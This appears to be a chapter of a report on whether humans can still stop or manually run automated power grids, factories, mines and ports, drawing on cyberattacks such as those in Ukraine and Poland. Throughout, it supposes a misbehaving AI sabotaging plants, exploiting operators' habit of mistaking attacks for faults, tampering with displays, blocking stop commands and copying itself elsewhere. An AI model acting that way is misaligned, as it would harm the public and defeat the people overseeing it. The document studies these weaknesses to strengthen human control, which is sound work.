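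Hackers have already forced several infrastructure operators to switch to manual control. The attackers were people, but the operators faced much the same problem as they would with a runaway AI system, because they could no longer rely on their screens or their own commands.

### Closing the breakers by hand

On December 23, 2015, intruders remotely opened breakers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine within about half an hour. More than 225,000 customers lost power, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial cyber incidents. The first public figure, 80,000, came from an update by one of the three companies, according to SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the power industry's information-sharing center.

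The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. Power was out for one to six hours, depending on the area, according to Kim Zetter's *Inside the Cunning, Unprecedented Hack of Ukraine's Power Grid* (2016), in Wired. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016), at George Mason University, says only that the outage lasted less than 10 hours. It considers the overall impact relatively low, noting that 225,000 customers were affected in a country of over 40 million people. But a customer is usually a whole household, so more than half a million people may have lost power.

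Restoring the control systems took much longer. Two months after the attack, ICS-CERT announced that all three companies "continue to run under constrained operations", as quoted in Tripwire's *U.S. ICS-CERT Confirms Cyber Intrusions Behind Ukraine Power Outages* (2016). Zetter reports that workers were still operating some breakers by hand then. The utilities could therefore supply electricity for months without full automatic control, though they needed more people and had less warning of faults.

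Crews could restore power by hand partly because the attack had left the lines and transformers intact, and they only had to reconnect them. A substation breaker usually stores the energy for its next movement in a spring, which a worker standing beside it can release without a computer. Many breakers also have a selector switch that disables remote control, so an intruder can't open them again after the crew leaves. The companies also had enough people who knew the equipment, and dispatchers could direct them by phone.

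The number of crews largely determines how long such a recovery takes. If N substations need a visit, each visit takes h hours including the drive, and c crews share the work equally, the last customers get their power back after about

(N / c) × h

The company that serves the region around Kyiv lost about 30 substations and took roughly three hours to restore them. If we guess that each visit took an hour and a half, the company would have needed 15 crews. Five crews would have taken nine hours.

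A year later, hackers attacked again, at a transmission substation near Kyiv. Staff switched to manual control and restored full service in about 75 minutes. Experts told Zetter that American utilities might do worse, because many of their control systems have no manual backup.

### Poland's unattended wind and solar farms

On December 29, 2025, ten years after the first Ukrainian blackout, hackers attacked energy sites in Poland that depended much more on remote control than Ukraine's had. The national cyber response team CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large combined heat and power plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB*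 (2026).

The intruders damaged equipment in the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. The distribution companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the large heating plant, security software blocked the attack, and customers did not lose heat.

Ministers initially made the attack sound more dangerous than officials later did. Notes from Poland (2026), a news site, reported in January that the government believed the attack had brought the country "very close to a blackout". A month later Paweł Olszewski (2026), a state secretary at the digital ministry, told parliament that there had been no danger of a nationwide blackout. He wrote that even fully successful attacks could have cut electricity and heat only in a limited area. CERT Polska likewise says the grid would have remained stable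 even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

The farms kept running because most industrial devices stay in their last known state when they lose communication, as SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid* explains. This default protects customers when a link breaks, but it makes cutting a link a poor way to stop a machine. If an AI had already set a plant to run dangerously, disconnecting the AI might leave those settings in place until somebody arrived to change them.

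CERT Polska describes substations of this kind as typically unmanned, and an executive at the security firm Dragos told SecurityWeek that some of the damaged devices could not be restored in the field. Technicians therefore had to travel to the sites with replacements. In Ukraine, crews mostly had to operate equipment that still worked.

An earlier attack shows how long such visits can take. In February 2022, a cyberattack on a satellite network cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind turbines made by the German company Enercon. Enercon's service teams worked "round the clock", but it took nearly eight weeks to reconnect more than 95 percent of the turbines, according to Modern Power Systems' *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (2022).

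Only one of the Polish sites suffered a real interruption. In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* described an attack on a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. At about 7 a.m., the attack shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats process water. At about 7:30, staff began resetting the affected controllers and reloading their programs from backups, so the outage was short and no customer lost heat or electricity.

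The people on site succeeded, though they repaired the automation rather than running the plant without it. They also began work without knowing that this was an attack, because maintenance was under way that morning and the plant's managers assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. The intruder remained in the network until about 10:10, more than two and a half hours after the recovery began, and could presumably have interfered again. An AI that sabotaged a plant might gain time in the same way, because operators see many faults and very few attacks.

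### Norsk Hydro's return to paper

Manual fallback is harder for a factory that makes thousands of different products. On March 19, 2019, ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them, spread through Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company with about 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups while its plants worked with whatever they had.

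The company's updates over the following week show large differences between its businesses.

| Business | Production in the first week or so |
|---|---|
| Energy; bauxite and alumina | Normal |
| Primary metal; rolled products | Close to normal, with more manual work |
| Extruded products | About half at first, then 70 to 80 percent |
| Building systems | Almost at a standstill |

The smelters did well because their work changes little from day to day. Current runs through the same row of cells for months or years, and workers already tend the cells on the factory floor. Smelters also have a strong reason to keep running, because the metal can freeze in the cells if the current stops for several hours.

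Extrusion plants push hot aluminum through a shaped die to make parts such as window frames. Each order needs its own die, alloy and length, and most of those details were on computers that nobody could use. Workers could still run many of the presses, but they needed the order details to know what to make. Paper copies of orders and settings would have helped them more than extra workers.

Joe Tidy of the BBC reported in 2019 that long-retired workers returned to some plants to help colleagues run production the old way. Many other production lines stopped. Estimates of the company's losses range from about 550 million to 800 million kroner, or roughly $60 million to $90 million at the time.

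Relying on retired workers is worrying for anyone who depends on manual fallback. They could help because the company had automated their jobs recently enough that they were still alive and could be reached. In another 20 years, a plant in the same position may have no former manual operators left to call.

### Why people lose the ability

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained most of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is supposed to watch a machine that was installed because it does the job better than a person, and to take over when it fails.

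She gives several reasons to expect trouble at that moment. Physical skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may handle the controls like a beginner. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use. An operator who takes over suddenly doesn't know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Even a motivated person can't watch closely for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens.

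Bainbridge also saw that the problem would take a generation to appear. The operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and the new automated systems depended on skills that later operators would never acquire. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Pilots provide the best evidence, since airlines automated early and simulators can measure how well a person flies. In *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience in air transport pilots* (2010), Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues had 66 airline pilots fly a simulator by hand. The amount of hand flying the pilots had done recently predicted parts of their performance, especially airspeed control. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 pilots on a landing approach without the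 usual automatic aids. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots.

Both studies compare different groups of pilots instead of following the same people over time, so other differences between the groups, such as long-haul captains tending to be older, may explain part of the gap. But long-haul captains also tend to have more total flying hours, which should have helped them if skill lasted without practice.

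Casner, Geven and colleagues found a different pattern in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and move the controls was mostly intact, though many seldom practiced. They had much more difficulty with the thinking hand flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation flew had more of these problems.

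This suggests that a drill in which workers only turn valves trains the part of the skill that lasts longest. Workers also need practice working out a plant's state when they can't trust its displays. If an AI had tampered with those displays, this would be the hardest part of taking manual control.

Pilots probably lose less skill than people in most other automated jobs, because they still take off by hand, usually land by hand, and have regular simulator checks. Staff at a water company that last ran its pumps by hand ten years ago get no comparable practice.

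Retirement removes whatever practice does not preserve. Suppose that everyone at a utility can run it by hand on the day it automates, that 8 percent of the staff leave each year, and that their replacements never learn. The share of staff who still know how after t years is

0.92^t

Suppose everyone on a utility's staff can run the system by hand, 8 percent of them leave each year, and their replacements never learn how. The share who can do it falls to 66 percent after five years, 43 percent after ten and 19 percent after twenty. The 8 percent is invented, but the pattern explains why a utility may not notice the loss. For the first decade, somebody on shift usually remembers how to run the system by hand, so an emergency goes well and managers conclude that the fallback works.

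Owners also remove manual controls. A company replacing an old panel of switches and dials can save money by installing a screen, and a new valve may come with an electric motor and no handwheel. Lost controls are harder to restore than lost skills, because training takes weeks or months, while refitting local controls means buying equipment and shutting down part of the plant.

Finally, people could never have run some processes by hand, even with training. A worker can open a valve every few minutes for days, but a solar farm's electronics need adjusting thousands of times a second.

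### Running a power plant by hand

An operator who switches a power plant to "manual" usually still works through its computers, setting a valve's position on a screen so that the control system moves the valve. That is enough if an automatic setting is faulty, but not if someone has taken over the control system. Operators then need controls that work without it, and what they can do with those controls depends on the kind of plant.

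Old hydroelectric stations are among the easiest to run by hand. A person can often open the gates from a panel beside the turbine, and the station needs little outside power to start. Many now have no staff on site, and a few people supervise many machines from a remote operations center. The panel may still be there, but a crew has to travel to it and know how to use it.

Steam and gas turbines are much less forgiving. Suppose that a turbine and generator store as much energy in their rotation as the plant produces in five seconds, a typical figure. If the plant suddenly loses its whole load, the formula used earlier for grid frequency gives an initial acceleration of

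60 / (2 × 5) = 6 hertz per second

That is 10 percent of normal speed each second. Turbines usually have a safety device that shuts them down at about 10 percent above normal speed, so it has to act after roughly a second. People can't do this themselves, but they can tend pumps and valves while a device called a governor regulates the turbine's speed. A useful fallback for such a plant therefore includes a simple governor and safety devices that do not depend on the main computers.

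Wind and solar farms can't practically be run by hand to generate power, because their power electronics need software, but a technician can still stop a turbine or open the farm's breaker.

All of these plants are much easier to stop than to run. One trained person can shut down a gas turbine that a whole crew could not operate without computers. Automation therefore leaves people with much of their ability to stop a plant but takes away their ability to run it themselves. An official with a working switch to disconnect an AI that runs power plants might not dare to use it, because nobody could run the plants in its place.

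### What US nuclear rules require

Nuclear reactors are the main exception to the trend toward unstaffed plants. Under section 50.54 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, a licensed operator must be at the controls of a conventional reactor whenever it is running, and a more senior operator must be in the control room. Only licensed operators, or trainees under their supervision, may work the controls. Anyone who uses other equipment that could change the reactor's power needs the consent of the operator at the controls.

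Under these rules, a grid computer or an AI managing a data center's electricity can request more power from a conventional reactor, but the human operator has the legal authority to refuse. A separate design rule requires the plant to have equipment outside the control room that can promptly shut the reactor down and keep it safe if the control room is lost.

Developers of small reactors want fewer staff, because a reactor that produces a few megawatts can't earn enough to pay for a full control room crew. The commission has responded with a more flexible framework called Part 53. The version it proposed in October 2024 would let companies justify their staffing by analysis instead of following a fixed table. It would also create a simpler operator license for reactors that stay safe without any human action. Those operators would still have to monitor the reactor and be able to start a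 shutdown from wherever they were working.

Such a design still lets a person stop the reactor, but that person may no longer be near it. The shutdown command would then depend on a communication link, and the Polish attack shows that an intruder can break one. A reactor that shut itself down whenever it lost contact would solve that problem, but then anyone who could cut the link could also turn off the power.

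### Drills, black-start tests and their cost

Practice is the obvious remedy. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on routine flights. This adds little cost because the aircraft are flying anyway. A power company can similarly run one substation from its local panel for a day while the rest of the network stays on automatic control.

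Some practice is already required for the grid. A black start restarts a power system after a total blackout, beginning with a few stations that can start without outside power. NERC's black-start restoration standard requires a test of each such station at least once every three years, and at least two hours of restoration training every two years for field workers who have special switching tasks in the plan. Two hours is very little for a task that may last days, though many utilities do more.

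A black-start test shows that a station can start without the grid, but the station's own control computers normally work throughout. A station could pass every time and still be useless if people had to disconnect those computers. A better test for AI emergencies would bar staff from using the control system, the company network or mobile phones, and measure how much of the plant they could run.

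The US government held exercises closer to this from 2018, when its defense research agency, DARPA, had utility crews restart an isolated grid on Plum Island, New York, while a team of hackers attacked it. Ukraine's experience also inspired the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2019 as part of a defense bill. The act funded a pilot program to study simpler equipment, including analog devices and manual controls, for the most important points on the grid, but it did not require utilities to install any of it.

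PJM's customers have paid roughly $70 million a year for black-start service, or about a dollar for each person in PJM's region. Keeping people close to equipment costs more.

Suppose a company has 30 unattended sites. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, so keeping one person at every site would require 150 people. At $120,000 each, they would cost $18 million a year. Keeping six traveling crews of two on duty around the clock would require 60 people and cost $7.2 million. If each visit took an hour and a half, the crews would reach all 30 sites in seven and a half hours. These figures are invented, but they show why companies choose remote control, and why requiring a shared group of crews is more realistic than requiring a person at every site. The crews could do maintenance on ordinary days, which would offset part of their cost.

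A company has little reason to pay for drills in manual operation voluntarily, because most of the benefit in an emergency goes to its customers and to other companies that depend on them. A manager who cuts the training budget will probably have moved on before anyone needs the skill.

### Government advice and legal duties

Governments have recently begun to tell operators to keep the ability to run infrastructure by hand. In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and three other federal bodies published *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, a short list of basic protections for industrial systems that includes practicing manual operation. That October, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged companies to plan how they would keep working without their computers. Companies also need a paper copy of the plan, because they couldn't read one stored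 only on those computers.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies, warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they would need when it fails. In February 2026, after the Polish attack, CISA added that operators' emergency plans should account for control devices that no longer work at all. None of this advice is binding.

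Norway has gone further. Its regulation on security and preparedness in the power supply requires companies to plan for the failure of their control systems, including by operating their facilities manually. The requirement suits Norway because most of its electricity comes from hydropower stations, many of which people can still run from a local panel. A country that relied on solar farms would find a similar rule much harder to meet.

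Polish law is less specific. Olszewski wrote in another reply to parliament that operators of essential services must have measures to keep working through disruptions. The government also held a national cyber exercise in late 2025. A company might meet this general duty with spare computers and good backups, as the smaller heating plant did. These work well when a controller breaks, but they may not help if the operator also distrusts the software on the backup.

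In the United States, Montana came close to requiring companies to be able to return AI-controlled infrastructure to human control. Its Right to Compute Act, Senate Bill 212, became law in April 2025. Under the bill as introduced, a company using an AI system to control critical infrastructure, wholly or partly, would have had to be able to disable that control and hand the facility back to people within a reasonable time. Each year, it would also have had to review and test a plan for running the facility without the AI.

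Legislators removed those duties before passing the bill. The enacted text requires the company to write a reasonable risk management policy after it deploys the AI, taking account of recognized standards such as NIST's. A sensible policy would include manual fallback, but the act does not require it. Descriptions of the act that mention a mandatory shutdown rely on the earlier version.

The main part of the act may even make it harder to stop an AI by physical means. It protects people's right to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes, and requires any government restriction on that right to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Stopping a dangerous AI would surely count as a compelling interest. But a data center's lawyers could argue that cutting power to the whole building was not narrow enough, and a state official would need to be ready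 to answer that argument while the AI was still running.

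## Xiaomi's and Fanuc's factories: who remains when the lights are out

A factory is usually safer to stop than a power station, because most of its customers can wait. But as factories automate, fewer people stand close enough to stop one by hand. In lights-out operation, production runs for long periods with nobody on the floor. The two best-known examples are the factories of the Japanese company FANUC, where robots build more robots, and a phone factory that the electronics company Xiaomi runs in Beijing, though people still work at both.

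### FANUC's factories in Japan

FANUC makes industrial robots, machine tools and the controllers that guide them. FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant northeast of Tokyo that opened in 2018 and makes robot parts. Robots pick raw workpieces out of a jumble and load them into machine tools. The plant has 13 groups of equipment, each with four to six machine tools and four to six robots. Driverless carts move the parts between stages, and a conveyor takes them to the factory next door, where other robots assemble them into new robots. FANUC still finds visual inspection and screw checks difficult to automate.

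People often repeat that FANUC's robots can run for 30 days without supervision. RCR Wireless attributes this claim to a 2003 CNN article. *Direct input and output system*, a paper based on an interview with the engineer who devised FANUC's material-handling system, describes 720 hours (30 days) of unattended manufacturing. Both figures may come from the same design goal. In its current company profile, FANUC (2026) claims only "long hours" of unmanned machining, including nights and weekends. A weekend from Friday evening to Monday morning is about 60 hours.

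Small faults make longer runs difficult. Suppose that each of the 13 groups picks up 60 parts an hour and that one pickup in 1,000 goes wrong. The plant would have about 47 faults in a 60-hour weekend. FANUC's robots automatically try again after a fault such as a camera failing to find a part. If this fixed 99 percent of faults, an average of 0.47 per weekend would still need a person, and the chance of a weekend with none would be

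e^(−0.47) ≈ 63%

Over 30 days, the average would be 5.6 faults, and the chance of none would be about 0.4 percent. These rates are invented, and one fault would usually stop only one group of machines. Still, the example shows why a plant can often run unattended for a weekend but seldom for a month.

FANUC's European head told a trade magazine that "only a handful of people" work at some of its factories, most of them engineers who receive alarms on their phones (Controls, Drives & Automation, *Leading by example*, 2021). Anderson (2014), in *More Robots = More Jobs*, describes seeing rows of untended machines and a single worker, who seemed to be cleaning or lubricating them. But he was on a tour for customers, so FANUC chose what he saw.

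FANUC's own publications show that people do more than this. Workers assemble heavy units for its molding machines with help from robots. At Tsukuba, the company monitors the temperature partly to protect workers from heatstroke. The group had 10,113 employees in March 2025, though this includes researchers, sales staff and repair engineers around the world.

### Xiaomi's phone factory

Xiaomi's factory opened in 2024 and has 11 production lines. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, said that year that "100% of the key processes are automated", according to New Atlas. *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (Chiang, 2025) reports a figure of 81 percent from a Xiaomi marketing director. Both could be true if the remaining 19 percent is work that Xiaomi doesn't consider key, but neither figure shows how many workers the machines replaced.

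In Xiaomi's smartphone factory, machines place tiny components on circuit boards, test up to 40 boards at a time, attach the phones' back covers and check for leaks. People load components into the placement machines and move finished phones to the packaging equipment, according to Huy Duc's *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (2026). SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* also lists supervision and maintenance as human jobs. The lines run around the clock with "minimal human presence", and Xiaomi has not claimed that they run for any particular period without people.

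Chiang visited on a press tour that Xiaomi organized, and Huy Duc relied largely on what the company said. Neither gives the number of workers. Xiaomi's production figures are inconsistent, and its automation figures may be just as unreliable. One phone every six seconds is about 5.3 million a year, roughly half of the 10 million that Xiaomi gives as the factory's capacity. Reaching 10 million would take a phone every 3.2 seconds, close to the three seconds that New Atlas reported in 2024.

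### How common lights-out factories are

The trade magazine *Assembly* strictly defines a lights-out factory as one where human hands never touch the product. Xiaomi's factory does not meet that definition, and FANUC's would meet it only for some processes. TWI, a British engineering research organization, says there have been relatively few unmanned factories. One reason is cost. An IBM manager quoted in *Working Without Workers*, an older press article, said his company had once hoped to assemble printers with no people, but found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money".

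Factory robots are quickly becoming more common. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. The total in use reached 5 million, more than double the number seven years earlier. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

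China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, and the United States came second with about 38,500. Electronics factories installed 96,400 of China's new robots and carmakers installed 78,900, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Most of these robots probably work alongside many people. The federation counts robots, so its figures don't show how many factories run unattended.

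### How people stop an automated factory

Safety engineers give people several ways to stop a machine, and most work without the machine's ordinary software. The most familiar is the emergency stop, a red button on a yellow background. Pressing it opens an electrical circuit that has to stay closed for the motors to run. A broken wire also opens the circuit, so it normally stops the machine too.

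The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, requires the button to override every other function of the machine. The button must stay in once someone presses it, and only a person at that button may release it. Releasing it must not by itself restart the machine. These rules are useful against a misbehaving AI because software can't pull out a latched button.

A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, allows two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts power to the motors at once, and the other uses that power to brake the machine before cutting it. Braking first is often safer for a fast robot arm or a spinning tool. A third kind of stop, which leaves the motors powered, is acceptable for routine pauses but not for emergencies.

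In a large plant, the button usually sends its signal through a safety controller, a small computer that handles only protective functions and has duplicated circuits that check each other. For industrial robots, designers usually aim for less than one dangerous failure per million hours in each safety function, or a chance below 0.9 percent over a year of continuous operation. This figure covers random faults and assumes that nobody is tampering with the controller.

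In 2017, intruders tampered with safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers detected an error and shut the plant down, which led to the attack's discovery. The case is a reason to keep safety controllers off the company network, or at least to require someone to turn a physical key before anybody can reprogram them. Meanwhile, manufacturers are bringing safety and ordinary control closer together. FANUC, for example, has introduced a safety controller built into its robot controller. A combined controller can be just as safe as a separate one if the ordinary software can't alter the safety functions, but auditors would have to check that.

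Interlocks stop machines without anyone pressing a button. For example, a switch on the gate of a robot's enclosure cuts power to the motors when someone opens the gate. Each machine also has a main isolator, a switch that disconnects it from its electricity supply. Workers can padlock the isolator in the off position, and US rules generally require them to lock out a machine before they repair it. The padlock is the best protection against a restart by remote command, though trapped air pressure or a raised load can still move parts of the machine.

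An emergency stop halts the motors, but it normally leaves the control computers on so that staff can see what went wrong. An AI on those computers would keep running, and one that controlled the factory from a distant data center would lose only its use of the machines. Stopping the machines may be enough if the danger is what the factory is making, but if the AI is also breaking into banks, officials have to shut down the computers it runs on too.

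### When nobody is on the floor

An unattended factory can have all of these controls in working order, but a button is useless until somebody reaches it. According to *Working Without Workers*, staff at one company came in after an unattended night to find "things all over the floor", and the company had lost the quarter's profit in a few hours.

Interlocks do little to replace the missing people. An enclosure gate stops the robots when someone opens it, which never happens in an empty building. Other automatic trips respond to overloads, excessive speed or fire. None of these would stop machines that were working perfectly but making something nobody had ordered.

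An engineer at home can send a stop command over the network, but an AI or intruder might block it. A dedicated safety link is stronger because the machines stop if they lose its signal, though a failed link would also halt production. A cheaper safeguard would be a timer wired into the safety circuit that stops production unless somebody on site turns a key every 12 hours. A 60-hour weekend would need about five visits, which would cost much less than staffing the building throughout.

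Delay matters less at these factories than at a data center, where an AI could copy itself elsewhere in minutes. When FANUC completed its 750,000th robot, it was making about 8,000 robots a month, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If an engineer took an hour to arrive, FANUC would build about 11 more robots. A factory that handled explosive or toxic materials would need a much faster response.

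The utility's breaker is also more effective against a factory. Few factories have enough backup power to keep production going, so cutting off the grid would stop most of the machines at once. FANUC has 8.6 megawatts of solar panels and planned to reach 14.6 in fiscal year 2026, but ordinary solar equipment shuts itself off when the grid goes down. The panels would keep machines running only if the company had also equipped the site to operate independently of the grid.

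The public could cope fairly easily with a shutdown at either company. A day without new phones would be expensive for Xiaomi but a minor inconvenience for everyone else. Stopping a plant that makes insulin or water-treatment chemicals could cause serious harm within weeks, so officials would need to know how much was in stock before shutting it down.

### The work that people still do

Yamafuji (2009) noted in *Unmanned Production Using Intelligent Robots* that a factory still needs people to clear faults even if machines do all the direct work. The table shows what would happen if people stopped doing this and three other kinds of work.

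| Work | If people stop doing it | How far machines have taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Loading materials and removing products | Production usually stops within hours | Almost completely in FANUC's machining; partly at Xiaomi |
| Clearing faults | Machines stop one by one over hours or days | Robots retry simple tasks; people handle the rest |
| Changing over to a new product | The factory keeps making the old one | Software shortens the setup |
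| Maintenance | Output falls over weeks or months | Sensors predict some failures; people mostly do the repairs |

Workers can stop production most quickly by refusing to load new reels of components. Suppose Xiaomi's 11 lines share the work equally and together finish a phone every six seconds, so each line finishes one every 66 seconds. If each phone needed 20 of some tiny component and a reel held 10,000, the reel would run out after about nine hours. The reel and component counts are invented, but without new reels the line would probably stop within a day.

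Loading is also one of the easier jobs to automate. In 2025, 59 percent of new robots worldwide went to moving materials and tending machines, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. FANUC already has an automated warehouse that feeds some of its machines. A bigger warehouse would let a plant run longer between deliveries, so the workers' refusal would take longer to have an effect.

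People will probably keep clearing faults for longer, because every fault is a little different. The engineers who do this work are hard to replace quickly, and they know how to keep a machine from restarting. But the owner would need only a few replacements, as at data centers, and could perhaps get them from the equipment's manufacturer.

Refusing maintenance works slowly, as it does at data centers, but it lets outsiders put pressure on the owner. FANUC keeps more than 3 million repair parts and serves customers from over 280 locations, so it could withhold parts and engineers from a factory it considered dangerous. The effect would be smaller in China, where domestic companies supplied 55 percent of the robots installed in 2025.

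Workers who can physically stop a machine don't always have legal protection for doing so. A convention of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labor agency, protects workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. An employee who pressed a stop button because a robot was about to hit somebody would usually be safe from punishment, but one who stopped a line because its AI was ordering strange parts might be dismissed.

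Managers have the authority to stop production, but in an unattended factory they depend on software to know what is happening and on a few engineers to carry out their instructions. A company could reduce both problems by giving every engineer standing permission to stop the plant if the AI behaves suspiciously, and by having someone regularly compare the products with what was ordered.

### General-purpose and humanoid robots

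Robot makers are trying to automate the remaining jobs with machines that can learn several tasks. Humanoids appeal to factory owners because they could use workstations designed for people. So far, the public evidence about humanoids comes mostly from their manufacturers and concerns material handling and simple assembly.

In November 2025, the American company Figure reported on an 11-month trial at BMW's car plant in South Carolina. Its humanoid robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding and ran for over 1,250 hours, about what one person works in 31 forty-hour weeks. The trial shows that humanoids can do useful work in a real plant, but it covered one carefully chosen task, and Figure's own engineers supported the robots.

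Xiaomi has tested humanoid robots in its car factory, which is separate from its phone plant. In March 2026 it reported that they had fitted nuts for three hours without help, succeeding 90.2 percent of the time on a line that finishes a car every 76 seconds. If the robots made one attempt per car, somebody would have to correct a failure about every 13 minutes. A worker correcting these failures is standing next to the robot and can easily stop it.

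Changeovers are also getting easier without humanoids. A new FANUC product, advertised as "Zero Programming. Just Place the Workpiece.", uses a camera and AI to set up machining jobs. A person or another robot still has to place the workpiece. These tasks are shrinking, but there is much less evidence that robots can clear unfamiliar faults or repair other machines on their own.

Mobile robots also make the main isolator less effective, because they carry their own batteries. If staff cut the power to a hall, the fixed robots would stop, but the mobile ones could keep moving, often for several hours. UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, has shown a humanoid that changes its own battery, so it could continue for as long as it found charged ones. FANUC has introduced a controller suited to battery power for mounting its robot arms on driverless carts.

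Stopping a humanoid robot safely is harder than stopping an arm bolted to the floor. A humanoid that suddenly loses power may fall on someone, so it may need to sit down or steady itself before the power is cut. The computer that keeps it balanced then has to keep working during an emergency stop, so the stop depends on more software. Engineers are writing a separate international standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance. Until robots can stop themselves dependably, staff may have to close the hall's doors, disconnect the chargers and wait for the batteries to run down.

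## Pilbara mines, Chinese ports and San Francisco taxis: machines supervised from afar

A stopped factory robot mostly inconveniences its owner, but a stopped vehicle can block other people. Mining companies, ports and taxi firms now run large fleets of driverless machines, and a small staff supervises each fleet from a remote operations center, sometimes in another country.

### Rio Tinto's trains and trucks in the Pilbara

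Rio Tinto mines iron ore in the Pilbara, a hot and thinly populated region of Western Australia, and runs much of the work from Perth, more than 1,500 kilometers away. Its driverless rail network became fully operational in June 2019. Rio Tinto says three locomotives hauled about 28,000 tonnes of ore on the first driverless delivery. The company has about 200 locomotives. An average round trip covers 800 kilometers and takes 40 hours, including loading and dumping.

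Rio Tinto ships roughly 330 million tonnes a year from the Pilbara, or about 32 such trainloads a day. A trip takes 40 hours, so some 54 trains must be out at any moment. Each train controls its own speed and responds to speed restrictions and alarms. Staff in Perth can watch through cameras on the locomotives and at public crossings.

Drivers used to change over mid-journey, and Rio Tinto says that taking them to and from the trains required almost 1.5 million kilometers of road travel a year. Ending those trips made the work safer, but the nearest person who could apply a brake by hand may now be hours away.

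The mines have driverless trucks too. Komatsu, one of Rio Tinto's two main suppliers, delivered its 300th around 2024, according to AlCircle's *Rio Tinto welcomes 300th Komatsu autonomous haulage truck at Pilbara operations, WA*. A truck follows mapped roads between the excavator and the dump and stops for obstacles, while a controller handles whatever it can't. Mining companies seldom publish how many trucks each controller supervises, but a couple of dozen is typical. Other jobs have moved to Perth without becoming fully automatic. Rio Tinto describes an operator there who runs a rock crusher in the Pilbara from a desk with eight large screens.

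People still work in the pits, where they drive most of the excavators, refuel the trucks and change tires. At driverless mines, they usually carry transmitters that stop every driverless truck within range. A controller can also close part of the mine or halt the whole fleet, and a truck that loses its radio link stops by itself. Yimin, a coal mine in Inner Mongolia, started using 100 battery-powered driverless trucks in 2025. The trucks have no cab, so nobody can climb in and brake, but they would stop within hours if staff switched off the charging equipment.

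A halt in the Pilbara would be expensive but tolerable. Each day without trains would delay about 900,000 tonnes of ore, worth some $90 million at $100 a tonne, but steelmakers usually have weeks of ore in stock.

A heavy train can be harder to keep stopped than to stop. In November 2018, a driver for the mining company BHP climbed down from a loaded ore train that had stopped on a slope in the Pilbara. Its electrically controlled brakes released after about an hour, and the train ran for about 90 kilometers with nobody aboard. Controllers in Perth derailed it by setting the track switches against it. This was an ordinary train with a driver, but a driverless train also needs brakes that hold without power or a signal.

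### Qingdao's automated container terminal

Qingdao, a port in eastern China, opened an automated container terminal in 2017. Cranes in the storage yard stack containers by themselves, and battery-powered carriers take them to and from the quay. The cranes that unload ships do most of each lift automatically, and remote operators take over for the difficult parts.

Chinese state media reported at the opening that nine remote operators could handle a ship that used to need about 60 workers. Several cranes work on a large ship at once, served by carriers and yard cranes, so each operator covers several machines. The figure is old and probably flattering, and it leaves out people who still work on the quay and aboard the ship, including the mechanics who repair the machines and the lashers who fasten and unfasten the containers.

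The cranes have emergency stop buttons like those in factories. Carriers at such terminals normally run inside a fenced area, and opening a gate stops the carriers in that zone. Cutting the power is also fairly safe, because a crane's brakes clamp when the electricity fails, leaving the container hanging. Stopping the machines doesn't block a public road, although ships would soon be waiting offshore.

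### Dockworkers who can still strike

At ports that rely more on human labor, workers can also stop the machinery by going on strike. On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. Container traffic there halted for three days, until employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years. The two sides put off the question of automation and settled it in January 2025. The contract, which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated equipment and lets employers add semi-automated machines only on terms that protect jobs.

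The union wanted to save jobs, but the contract also preserves its members' ability to refuse work. They can refuse selectively, as they did during the strike when they kept handling military cargo. A breaker that cuts off a whole terminal would stop that cargo too.

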